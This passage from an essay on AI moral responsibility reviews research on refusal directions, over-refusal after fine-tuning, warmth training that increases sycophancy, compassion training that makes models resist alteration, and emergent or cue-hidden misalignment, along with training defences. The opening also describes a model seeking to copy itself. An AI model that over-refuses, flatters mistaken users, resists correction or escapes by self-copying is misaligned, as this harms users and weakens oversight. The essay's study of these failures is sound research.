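It isn't obvious whether that model's values had changed or it was only misinformed. Someone who learned that she was about to be killed might also try to escape, even though her values hadn't changed. A developer could test this by convincing the model that the consortium's report was a forgery. If it then no longer wanted to copy itself, the false belief was probably responsible, and its earlier values may be intact. If it still wanted to, the training had changed more than its beliefs about the report.

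## Changing what a model refuses

If someone misinforms a medical assistant and it recommends a harmful dose as a result, it still wants the patient to recover. If the company instead trains the assistant to decline questions about doses, it may still know the right dose and believe that naming it would help. This training changes what the assistant is willing to do, but whether it also changes what the assistant values depends on what a refusal is.

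*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts every case in which a model declines to answer as a refusal, whether the reason is ethics, a safety guideline or ignorance. This makes refusals easy to count, but people decline for very different reasons. A doctor might refuse to name a dose over the phone because she is afraid of hurting someone she hasn't examined. A nervous trainee might say "I can't help with that" whenever he hears the name of a drug. Because the doctor refuses out of care, a manipulator would probably have to change something she values to stop her refusing. The trainee refuses by reflex, and he could lose that reflex without caring any more or less about patients.

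*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers some evidence that a model's refusals can differ from its judgements about harm. The researchers found one direction in the activations that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions, and another that distinguished refused from accepted ones. They then gave models harmless instructions and asked whether each one could cause harm. The models generally still answered "No" when they were steered along the refusal direction, but their answer changed to "Certainly" when they were steered along the harmfulness direction. This test is imperfect because "No" is also a word of refusal, so steering along the refusal direction might have produced it without any judgement about harm. But the researchers also found that models sometimes refuse requests they internally class as harmless, and that models which had learned to accept harmful requests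 still classed them as harmful.

A model that learns to refuse without believing that answering is harmful hasn't gained a value in Mele's sense, because it lacks the belief that refusing is good. But if the disposition to refuse was a model's only motivation to avoid causing harm, and training removes it, the model may still believe that harm is bad and no longer value avoiding it.

### One direction or many

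Early evidence suggested that refusal was a simple, separable part of a model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in the activations was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing this direction made chat models accept requests they had nearly always refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later studies found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of refusal directions spanning up to five dimensions in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, declining to answer an incomplete question, and declining to act as if the model were human. The similarity between the directions for different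 kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of these directions made the models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how a model declined, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals made because a model doesn't know the answer with refusals made for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. A set might ask for the phone numbers of a nonexistent person and a real private person, along with two similar questions that a model should answer. The two kinds of refusal had a large common component, and their differences became prominent mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and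 then specifies the reason.

If that is right, a model's refusal looks more like the trainee's than the doctor's. But the reason for refusing is not just added afterwards. A classifier trained on safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance, with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. This gap was already present in the early layers, so the models represented the two kinds of refusal somewhat differently from the start.

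Refusal also depends on the model's persona. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) gave two models a more compliant persona, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 2% in one and from 69% to 32% in the other. Removing the persona's influence in certain late layers restored refusals to about their original level, but removing a random direction did not. The models apparently still computed a signal to refuse, and the persona kept it from producing refusals. A developer who changes the persona for another reason may therefore change refusals too.

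### Fewer refusals in one domain

If refusal were made up of separate habits, one for each subject, a developer could remove one and leave the others in place. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by training two models with about 7 billion weights each to stop refusing in a single domain, either cybersecurity or a broader category that they called safety. They then measured how often the models refused in seven domains:

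| Refusal rate (%) | Mistral before | After cybersecurity | After safety | Qwen before | After cybersecurity | After safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
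| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |

The cybersecurity change was fairly local, apart from a 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals. The safety change spread to other domains, and Mistral's refusals fell by 57 points each in safety, cybersecurity and bias. Before the training, Mistral's internal representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other domains, whereas its representation of cybersecurity was closest to that of safety. When Mushtaq and colleagues also trained the models on examples of refusals from the other domains, many of the lost refusals returned, but Mistral's refusal rate for bias recovered only to 56.5%.

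Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but their evidence is lower refusal rates, and they did not test whether the models had become deceptive or malicious. They also did not fine-tune a copy on harmless data for comparison, so some of the drop in refusals might result from any further training. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5% after the safety change, which suggests that it had become less ready to refuse in general. This fits a suggestion in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that fine-tuning acts on a surface signal for refusal shared by many domains, while judgements of harm are more specific to each domain.

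### More refusals in one domain

The effects of teaching a model to refuse more can spread in the same way. The usual symptom is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, trained six models to refuse requests in one of five areas, including health. The table shows how much some of these fine-tunes changed refusals of the target requests and of harmless ones.

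| Fine-tune | Target requests refused | Shift | Harmless requests refused | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation, Qwen3-8B | 9.5% to 84.8% | 0.83 | 2% to 74% | 0.73 |
| Health, Gemma-3-4B, all layers | 4.6% to 99.4% | 0.99 | 0.4% to 83.4% | 0.83 |
| Health, Gemma-3-4B, selected weights | 4.6% to 52.2% | 0.50 | 0.4% to 9.6% | 0.09 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because López-Ávila and colleagues used 250 safe requests designed to look dangerous, but the effects of the first two fine-tunes clearly spread far beyond their targets. The political fine-tune also reduced unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to 0.14%. A model that declines three-quarters of safe requests will hardly ever do anything harmful, so this drop alone doesn't show that the model had come to care more about harm.

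The training data in both cases showed the models mainly what to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding harmless questions on the same topics as the harmful ones, with helpful answers. In a separate comparison, this cut refusals of similar harmless questions from 33% to 4%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 92% to 88%. A model that can make this distinction is closer to refusing for a reason. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly found that models were more likely to refuse a harmless request the closer its meaning was to cues extracted from harmful requests, which looks like the trainee's reflex. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that refusals of harmful requests shared one direction across tasks, while over-refusals had different directions in different tasks, so over-refusal isn't just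 the ordinary disposition to refuse set too high.

The selected-weights version in the table changed only about 5% of the weights, those most involved in refusal. It greatly reduced over-refusal, but it did not confine the change to health. When Kasliwal and colleagues gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model the same kind of health training, its refusal rate rose from 50% to 80% on a separate set of health requests and from 65% to 100% on legal requests. A developer might welcome both increases, but the second is still a change outside health. The model's scores for knowledge and mathematics fell by less than a point, while its score for following instructions fell from 73.9% to 68.9%. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each fine-tune only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

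Whether a model can be trained to refuse one task without also refusing others may depend on how it first learned them. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained tiny models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they saw. Some models practised both tasks equally from the start, while others began mostly with one and gradually received more of the other. The researchers then trained the models to refuse one of the tasks. Those that had practised both equally often began refusing the other task too, because the same part of the network handled both. The others had developed partly separate mechanisms for the two tasks and rarely did so.

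The comparison included only models that had already mastered both tasks, so the two groups behaved much alike before the fine-tune. The fine-tune was local in only one of them. Language models are far more complicated, but Son and colleagues found that order matters in them too. Models taught to refuse unsafe requests first and questions beyond their knowledge second lost much of their general ability, while models taught in the reverse order largely kept it.

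### A model that declines questions about doses

Suppose a company fine-tunes a released assistant to refuse questions about how much of a medicine a particular person should take, but still wants it to explain what medicines do and how to read a label. The baseline is the released assistant before this fine-tuning.

The company also needs a harmless copy, fine-tuned to answer the same questions carefully. In two of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, even training on harmless mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far.

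The company should count evasions as well as plain refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) distinguishes declining outright from changing the subject and from leaving information out, and an assistant could do any of these when someone asks about a dose. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Declines or evades | Released assistant | Copy trained to answer | Copy trained to decline |
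|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for a particular person | 5% | 4% | 95% |
| Other questions about medicines | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Legal and financial advice | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Cooking and household repairs | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Requests for help with serious harm | 92% | 91% | 93% |

The shift is 0.95 for dose questions and 0.07 for other questions about medicines. These results would count as local if the assistant's general ability and honesty had also stayed about the same. Honesty matters because an assistant could learn to decline by pretending not to know. If the rate for other questions about medicines had risen to 60%, the company would have created an assistant that avoids medicine in general. A large rise in the last row would also be a kind of spread, even if nobody minded it.

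The company could test whether the new refusals are a reflex by varying the wording and the risk separately. One question might ask which dose a 1960s trial used, which sounds like the training data but puts nobody in danger. Another might ask how many of the white tablets in the cupboard a confused father can have, without naming a medicine or a dose. A model refusing by reflex would probably refuse the first question and answer the second, whereas a model that cares about harm would do the opposite.

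All these tests could still miss a change of character. Askell and colleagues worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs" of that person. They describe this as a risk and don't report an experiment. An assistant that had learned the same lesson from dose questions might not refuse more often in other conversations, but it might add more disclaimers and send more people to experts they don't need. The company would have to check for this separately.

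### Blame for a refusal

Suppose a parent can't read the label on the medicine for their child's fever and asks the fine-tuned assistant how much to give. The assistant refuses and offers no other help, and the child gets worse. The released assistant would probably have answered.

If the fine-tune was local, Mele's condition doesn't excuse the assistant. Its old values already allowed some refusals, since it declined 5% of such questions before the training, and the training did not radically transform those values. Its concern for the child could still have led it to answer, or at least to say where to get urgent advice. But if it would have declined however desperate the parent was, it may have another excuse, because its reluctance would then be a mere urge, like that of Quinn's man with the radios.

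The conclusion is different for an assistant like the Gemma model that came to refuse 83% of harmless requests. Helpfulness was presumably its strongest value before, but now has little influence on what it does. On a strict reading, the model fails Mele's first clause because it had occasionally refused such requests before. But this seems no better a reason to blame the model than the daydreams of Sally's sister would be to blame her for murder.

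Frankfurt would ask whether the assistant wants to be moved by its reluctance to name a dose. If it does, it is responsible for declining, however the reluctance arose and however far it spread. If it would rather answer but declines anyway, it is like the addict who hates his craving. The evidence that models refuse some requests they class as harmless is consistent with this second case but doesn't establish it. A clinic receptionist, for example, may think that naming a dose would do no harm and still want to follow the clinic's rule against it.

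On Waller's view, the assistant deserves less blame for declining the parent's question, because the company intended that refusal. But suppose the same training also made the assistant decline to explain how to keep a feverish child comfortable. The company never wanted that refusal, so the assistant would be no less to blame for it. Under Mele's condition, by contrast, the assistant is more likely to be excused if the training spread far enough to displace its old concern for the child.

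## Adding a character trait

A refusal or a belief concerns a particular subject, such as drug doses, so a developer who changes one can check whether the change has spread to other subjects. Traits such as warmth, flattery and compassion are not tied to a subject. Being kind only in conversations about medicine is a good habit, but it does not amount to a kind character. When a developer adds a trait, "local" might therefore mean that only one trait has changed, or that the trait appears in only one area of conduct.

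The second meaning fits few traits. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, the more thoroughly a model learned a trait on one subject, the more often it showed that trait on others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that learned an evil, flattering or fabricating character from conversations on one subject also showed it on health, careers and car maintenance, although the evil character came through more weakly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gemma models that learned to be cautious with money also became clearly more cautious with computing time, but the effect was weaker for lives and another user's money.

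To judge whether adding a trait is a global change, it makes more sense to ask which other traits changed than whether the new trait affects every subject. A shy man who becomes slightly more confident at work and at home has not lost his old character.

### Compassion

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, more compassionate towards animals. They fine-tuned it on about 2,700 invented documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts. The documents described respected institutions finding that considering animals' welfare leads to better results, and that helpful, harmless and honest AI assistants naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. No document told the reader to care about animals. For comparison, they trained another copy on documents about urban density.

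Both copies then had further training on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. The test had 26 questions, such as how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park, and a judging model scored the answers on criteria such as whether they offered less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7%, and the other 44.8%. In a related comparison, the animal documents also raised scores for compassion towards people, though they never mentioned people. When asked about removing the Klyr, an invented species of newly discovered sea creatures, from their habitat, the model trained on animal documents leaned towards protecting them, while the baseline model only listed factors to weigh.

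In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the documents with sample conversations in which an assistant answers compassionately:

| Later training on unrelated examples | Score after documents | Score after conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The compassion persisted through later training relative to the urban-density copy, but its lead over the simpler method disappeared. The model trained on conversations also improved on the test after training unrelated to animals, which suggests that the test partly rewards fluent answers. The evidence about people is weaker because it comes from a short questionnaire, and the models, which had little training in conversation, often rambled.

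The models trained for compassion also deferred less to users and were more reluctant to accept offers to alter them. Concern for animals might well explain refusing to give up compassion to become better at mathematics, but it doesn't explain why these models were also more reluctant to give up abilities to gain compassion. Their answers about animals contained fewer practical recommendations than the urban-density copy's, perhaps because they avoided engaging with plans that could harm animals. Standard tests of power-seeking, acceptance of correction and resistance to misuse showed no significant change, so the side effects were probably modest.

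### Warmth

Training models to be warm had side effects less welcome than compassion for animals spreading to humans, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, the largest of which was GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked them about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

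The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. For example, a warm model might agree with an unhappy user that the Earth is flat.

The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold versions ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Fine-tuning by itself therefore can't explain the errors, although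 the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

It isn't obvious whether these models gained one trait or two. People often soften the truth to keep a relationship pleasant, so a model trained on human writing may learn that warmth usually involves not contradicting others. On that view, it gained one trait. But a good nurse can comfort a patient and still correct him, so the two can be separated. The company that asked for warmth would then also have reduced the weight its assistant gives to accuracy when somebody is upset. That is a second change, because a value system includes the relative strength of each value, even if the model values accuracy as much as ever in other conversations.

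### How much comes with one trait

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied whether changing one trait also changes others, using 24 traits such as cooperation, narcissism and caring about animals. They pushed three models towards one trait at a time, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, or rewards. After each attempt, they measured all 24 traits. When the intended trait had changed, the others typically changed by about a quarter as much.

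If the intended trait moves by 1 unit and each of the 23 other traits moves by 0.27, the others move by about 6 units in total. This sum exaggerates the side effects, because the traits overlap and random variation counts as movement. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that only the intended trait has changed.

Fine-tuning on good traits sometimes raised bad ones. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models more punitive and raised their willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations of the scores for that trait. It also made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, although cooperative people tend to be agreeable. Fine-tuning on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56 standard deviations. The largest effect of this kind came from training models to claim that they are sentient, which raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

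The intended trait doesn't cause all of these changes. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on data that expressed no particular trait, and its character still shifted a little. Training Qwen3.5-9B, a released assistant, on other traits made it, on average, care less about users, claim sentience more often and refuse fewer harmful requests. These shifts closely matched the differences between the assistant and its pretrained network (a correlation of 0.88). Some changes that seem to come with a new trait may therefore come from the model losing some effects of its assistant training. Each run was done only once, and the sample answers probably expressed more than one trait, so the figures for particular pairs of traits are rough.

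### A whole character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed many traits at once. For each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a secretly malicious one, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model acted out the character, and the researchers trained three small open models to prefer its answers to their own. They then had each model write 10,000 reflections on its character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on those too.

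To find out what training had changed, the researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. Another model then judged which trait it had chosen. Training made the models choose the desired traits more often and the opposite traits less often, although the training statements described only desired behaviour. The three original models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After all three had learned the loving character, the correlation was 0.87.

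Training gave three assistants with different habits much the same character. This resembles the case of the philosopher Beth, whose brainwashers made her care about the same things as Ann. The new character was hard to dislodge. Even when the original model had written the first reply in a conversation, the trained model usually continued in its new character.

But a preference for being supportive rather than pedantic doesn't show whether a model would lie to someone or help with a crime. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and casual versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. The original models had weaker preferences among the traits than the trained models did, so the training may have formed a character more than it replaced one. That would make it closer to original design than to what the psychologists did to Sally.

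Maiya and colleagues conclude that general ability suffered only under the malicious character, whose statements encourage misleading answers. Qwen's results look like another exception, though, because its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after it learned the loving character. This isn't a general pattern, since one of the other two models scored about the same and the other slightly better, but Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm models did worse on a version of this test.

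### Growth or a new character

The compassionate Llama is the best example of a new trait that resembles ordinary growth. In the models Hunter and colleagues studied, caring about animals, caring about users and agreeableness tended to rise and fall together, so strengthening one may strengthen a concern the assistant already has. People change in the same way. If a woman starts volunteering at an animal shelter and becomes more patient with her neighbours, we don't think she has been replaced. On De Marco's account, she could also use her old values to assess her new concern and so make it her own.

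Sally, however, disliked the petty teenager she had been and worked to change, whereas Llama did not assess anything before the training changed it. Its old values would have approved of the change, but that doesn't mean they played any part in it. Someone who forges your signature on a cheque to a charity you support has still left you out of the decision. But bypassing doesn't by itself remove responsibility, and it is a weak reason to excuse what the agent does when the new trait fits the old values.

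Suppose a company trains an assistant to be warmer, and it also becomes more likely to agree with mistaken users, less willing to refuse harmful requests and more inclined to say that it is sentient. This could happen if several traits depend on a shared persona structure, as some of the evidence suggests. Someone who had used the assistant for a year might reasonably call this a new character, and the change is no smaller because the company didn't intend it.

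It is less clear how many traits have to change. Nora, the treasurer, could lose all her pastimes and still be to blame for stealing, because her honesty would be intact. Similarly, making a model warmer might also give it a liking for poetry, puns and exclamation marks, or only a readiness to agree. The first would change more traits, but the second would matter more when a user is wrong about his medicine. The added changes that matter are those that weaken the value that would have opposed the act we are judging.

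### Chuck made kind

Models can learn more than their training data explicitly teaches. Researchers call it misalignment when training on bad car advice changes a model's conduct elsewhere, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh count it as a success when compassion for animals extends to people. Preferring the second result doesn't settle whether a good trait belongs to the agent any more than a bad one does.

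Mele's reversed case separates the two questions. The psychologists give Chuck Sally's kindness, and none of his old values contributes to his charitable deeds the next day, just as none of Sally's contributed to her killing George. If that excuses Sally, Chuck seems to deserve no credit for his deeds.

Some philosophers disagree. De Marco and Cyr describe theories on which responsibility requires, roughly, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Sally plausibly lost that ability overnight, while Chuck gained it. Dana Nelkin and Ann Whittle, who defend theories of this kind, hold that Chuck deserves praise. Such theories would justify treating good traits more leniently than bad ones, since implanting kindness gives an agent the ability that responsibility requires, and implanting cruelty can take it away.

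The theory explains Sally's case well. But the people Chuck helped could be glad of his deeds and still wonder whether to thank him or the psychologists. Nelkin and Whittle can reply that we also praise naturally kind people who did nothing to become kind. But Chuck had a character of his own, which he had chosen and worked for, and which would have led him to do the opposite. His kindness is good for everyone else, which is a reason to welcome the change but not to think that it came from him.

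A better reason for leniency in many cases is that the trait fits the existing character. If the psychologists had made Chuck slightly crueller, we would still blame him, and if they had made Sally slightly kinder, we would still give her credit. Developers have usually trained released assistants to be considerate, so a good trait tends to agree with their existing values and a bad one to oppose them. The leniency therefore depends on the starting point. If a developer took the secretly malicious model that Maiya and colleagues trained and made it loving, the model would be in much the same position as Chuck, unless we treat the assistant it once was as the baseline and call the change a repair.

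There is also some evidence that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep a character more than benign training does. Costa and Vicente had two Qwen models play assigned characters and measured how consistently they answered repeated questions. Consistency fell by 26% after training on good medical advice, and by 38% to 47% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For Matheson, who requires a coherent psychology, this could be a reason to excuse a model more readily after harmful training. But the good advice did some damage too, and adding cooperation, a seemingly harmless trait, made the models in the study by Hunter and colleagues more compliant with harmful requests. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a good trait changes nothing else.

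### Two warm assistants

Suppose two companies each train an assistant to be warmer. A man who is feeling low tells both assistants that he plans to replace his insulin with vitamins. The first assistant, which has changed only in warmth, comforts him and tells him the plan could kill him. The second has also become more willing to agree with unhappy people, so it comforts him and says the plan sounds sensible.

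The first assistant's warning came from values it had before the training, so only the credit for its kindness is in doubt. It is harder to blame the second assistant for agreeing. Under Mele's condition, it is excused only if none of its old values could still have led it to correct him. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the error rate of warm models was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the originals when users were both emotional and mistaken. Concern for accuracy probably still guides many answers in models like those, so they would not be excused under Mele's condition. An assistant that agreed with every unhappy user, whatever the danger, would come close to being excused.

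| Test | First assistant's kindness | Second assistant's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mele | Nothing rules out credit | Nothing rules out blame, if its old honesty could still have led it to correct him |
| Haji and Cuypers | Credit, if warmth left its standards for assessing reasons alone | Probably excused, because the training changed how much truth counts |
| De Marco | Nearly full credit | Less blame, especially if correcting him had become hard |
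| Frankfurt | Credit, if it wants to act on its warmth | Blame, if it wants to act on its wish to agree |
| Talbert | Credit, if it was kind out of concern for him | Blame, if it cared more about a pleasant conversation than about his life |
| Björnsson | Presumably somewhat less credit, since little past effort lies behind it | Less blame, but some |
| Waller | Less credit, because the company intended the kindness | No reduction in blame, because the company never intended the agreement |
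| Pereboom | No credit | No blame |

Waller's verdicts are least comfortable for the second assistant, because its company shares the credit for the kindness it intended, while the assistant's blame for the fault that came with it isn't reduced. On the other views in the table, the company's intention makes no difference to what the assistant deserves, and the company could still be to blame for releasing an assistant without checking how it treats people who are both unhappy and wrong.

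## Keeping a change narrow

A company that wants to make its assistant warmer without making it agree with mistaken users could try to confine the change during training. Researchers usually test ways of doing this on harmful data, for example by trying to teach a model to give bad legal advice without making it worse at anything else. Training only the last few layers confines the change somewhat when the data is unsafe advice. Other methods change what the training rewards, the wording of the training prompts, or which internal directions the training can use.

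### Penalising change

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that emergent misalignment is easy and narrow misalignment is hard. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) that a model can become broadly misaligned through a smaller change to its weights than narrow misalignment needs, and that the broad result is more stable. Similarly, "give bad advice" is a simpler instruction than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

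In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on one subject with 29 learning-rate schedules, which set how far the weights move at each step, to see whether any would keep the change narrow. No schedule improved the model's alignment elsewhere without worsening its fit to the narrow data.

A developer can make the broad solution more expensive by penalising any departure from the original model:

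total loss = training loss + λ · Σ p log(p/q)

p is the probability that the model in training gives to a possible next fragment of text, q is the probability that the original model gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the original model answers a question "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time. Moving to 80% and 20% gives a KL divergence of about 0.04, while moving to 50% each gives about 0.51, so the penalty mainly discourages large changes.

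Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and compared several defences. The table gives averages over the four subjects, from one run each.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for change | 1.6% | 19.2% |
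| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Mixing in selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the broad change but also prevented about half of the narrow one, partly because Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the training data, where the model was supposed to change. A developer could calculate it on unrelated prompts instead, but would have to choose them well, because the penalty would not discourage changes on other kinds of prompts.

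The penalty can also block harmless learning. When the model was trained to simplify algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, it got 30% to 38% of the answers right without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues also report Soligo's finding that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

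### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead said that the model always used capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

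Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model's general habits less when the examples are less surprising. If the prompt already leads the model to expect Spanish, training on Spanish answers should do little to make it speak Spanish everywhere. Similarly, we don't revise our opinion of an actor because he plays a murderer at the director's request.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice speaks German. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", which kept the German from spreading to an assistant called Bob, who had learned to speak Spanish. The same prompt didn't stop the spread without the earlier lesson about Alice.

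To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on odd tastes in art and music, and the models still learned each narrow behaviour. But the exact words mattered, and calling the assistant "evil" worked less well than calling it "malicious".

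The method depends on the prompt producing the trait it names. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to make models give bad advice, perhaps because the models refused, and that telling a model to play a villainous adviser worked better. Inoculation was also the weakest defence in the table above, although Kaczér and colleagues found it more effective in a larger model.

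Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training follows similar reasoning, since it reduces the pressure on the weights to shift that way. This defence failed badly when the training used rewards. One model improved from 66% to 91% on arithmetic with ordinary rewards, but fell to 38% when the researchers added the direction at full strength during training.

### Blocking internal directions

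Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes chosen directions from a model's activations during training, so that training cannot use them. Nadaf's experiment with the persona subspace worked the same way, and it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested a gentler, related method that leaves the directions in place and adds a penalty when training strengthens them.

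They started with one version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and one that had not. Using a sparse autoencoder, they listed the internal features that differed most between the two. They kept those that could make the original model misaligned when strengthened and improve the misaligned model when weakened. From these they selected 20 features that had a strong effect without making the answers incoherent. During a new fine-tune, the penalty for each feature that rises with misalignment was:

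λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original. The penalty applies only when z is above z₀, so training can still weaken the feature or change anything else. For features that fall with misalignment, the subtraction is the other way round.

Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers to general questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Also freezing the layers after the penalised one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Penalising the 20 features from financial training also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six of them, a fairly strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only 4%. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

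After several passes through the training data, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations in the penalised layer with those of the original model, the misalignment disappeared, so it must have passed through that layer. A new search of that layer found other features that could produce it. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment lower, but enough training would probably strengthen still others. A developer who uses this method should therefore test the model again whenever training continues.

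### Misalignment behind a cue

A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions can also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing harmless data with the harmful data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each remedy greatly reduced misalignment on the usual questions, but when they changed the questions to resemble the training data, some broad misalignment returned.

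In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest were safe. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

The effect was stronger with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary conversations made up the rest, GPT-4o seemed well aligned, and even at 90% it gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22% for the 20% mixture and 25% for the 90% mixture. The harmless data had hidden the change without removing much of it. The last row of the table above therefore calls for caution, because adding selected harmless examples is also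 a form of mixing.

Later training on harmless data worked better. A version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

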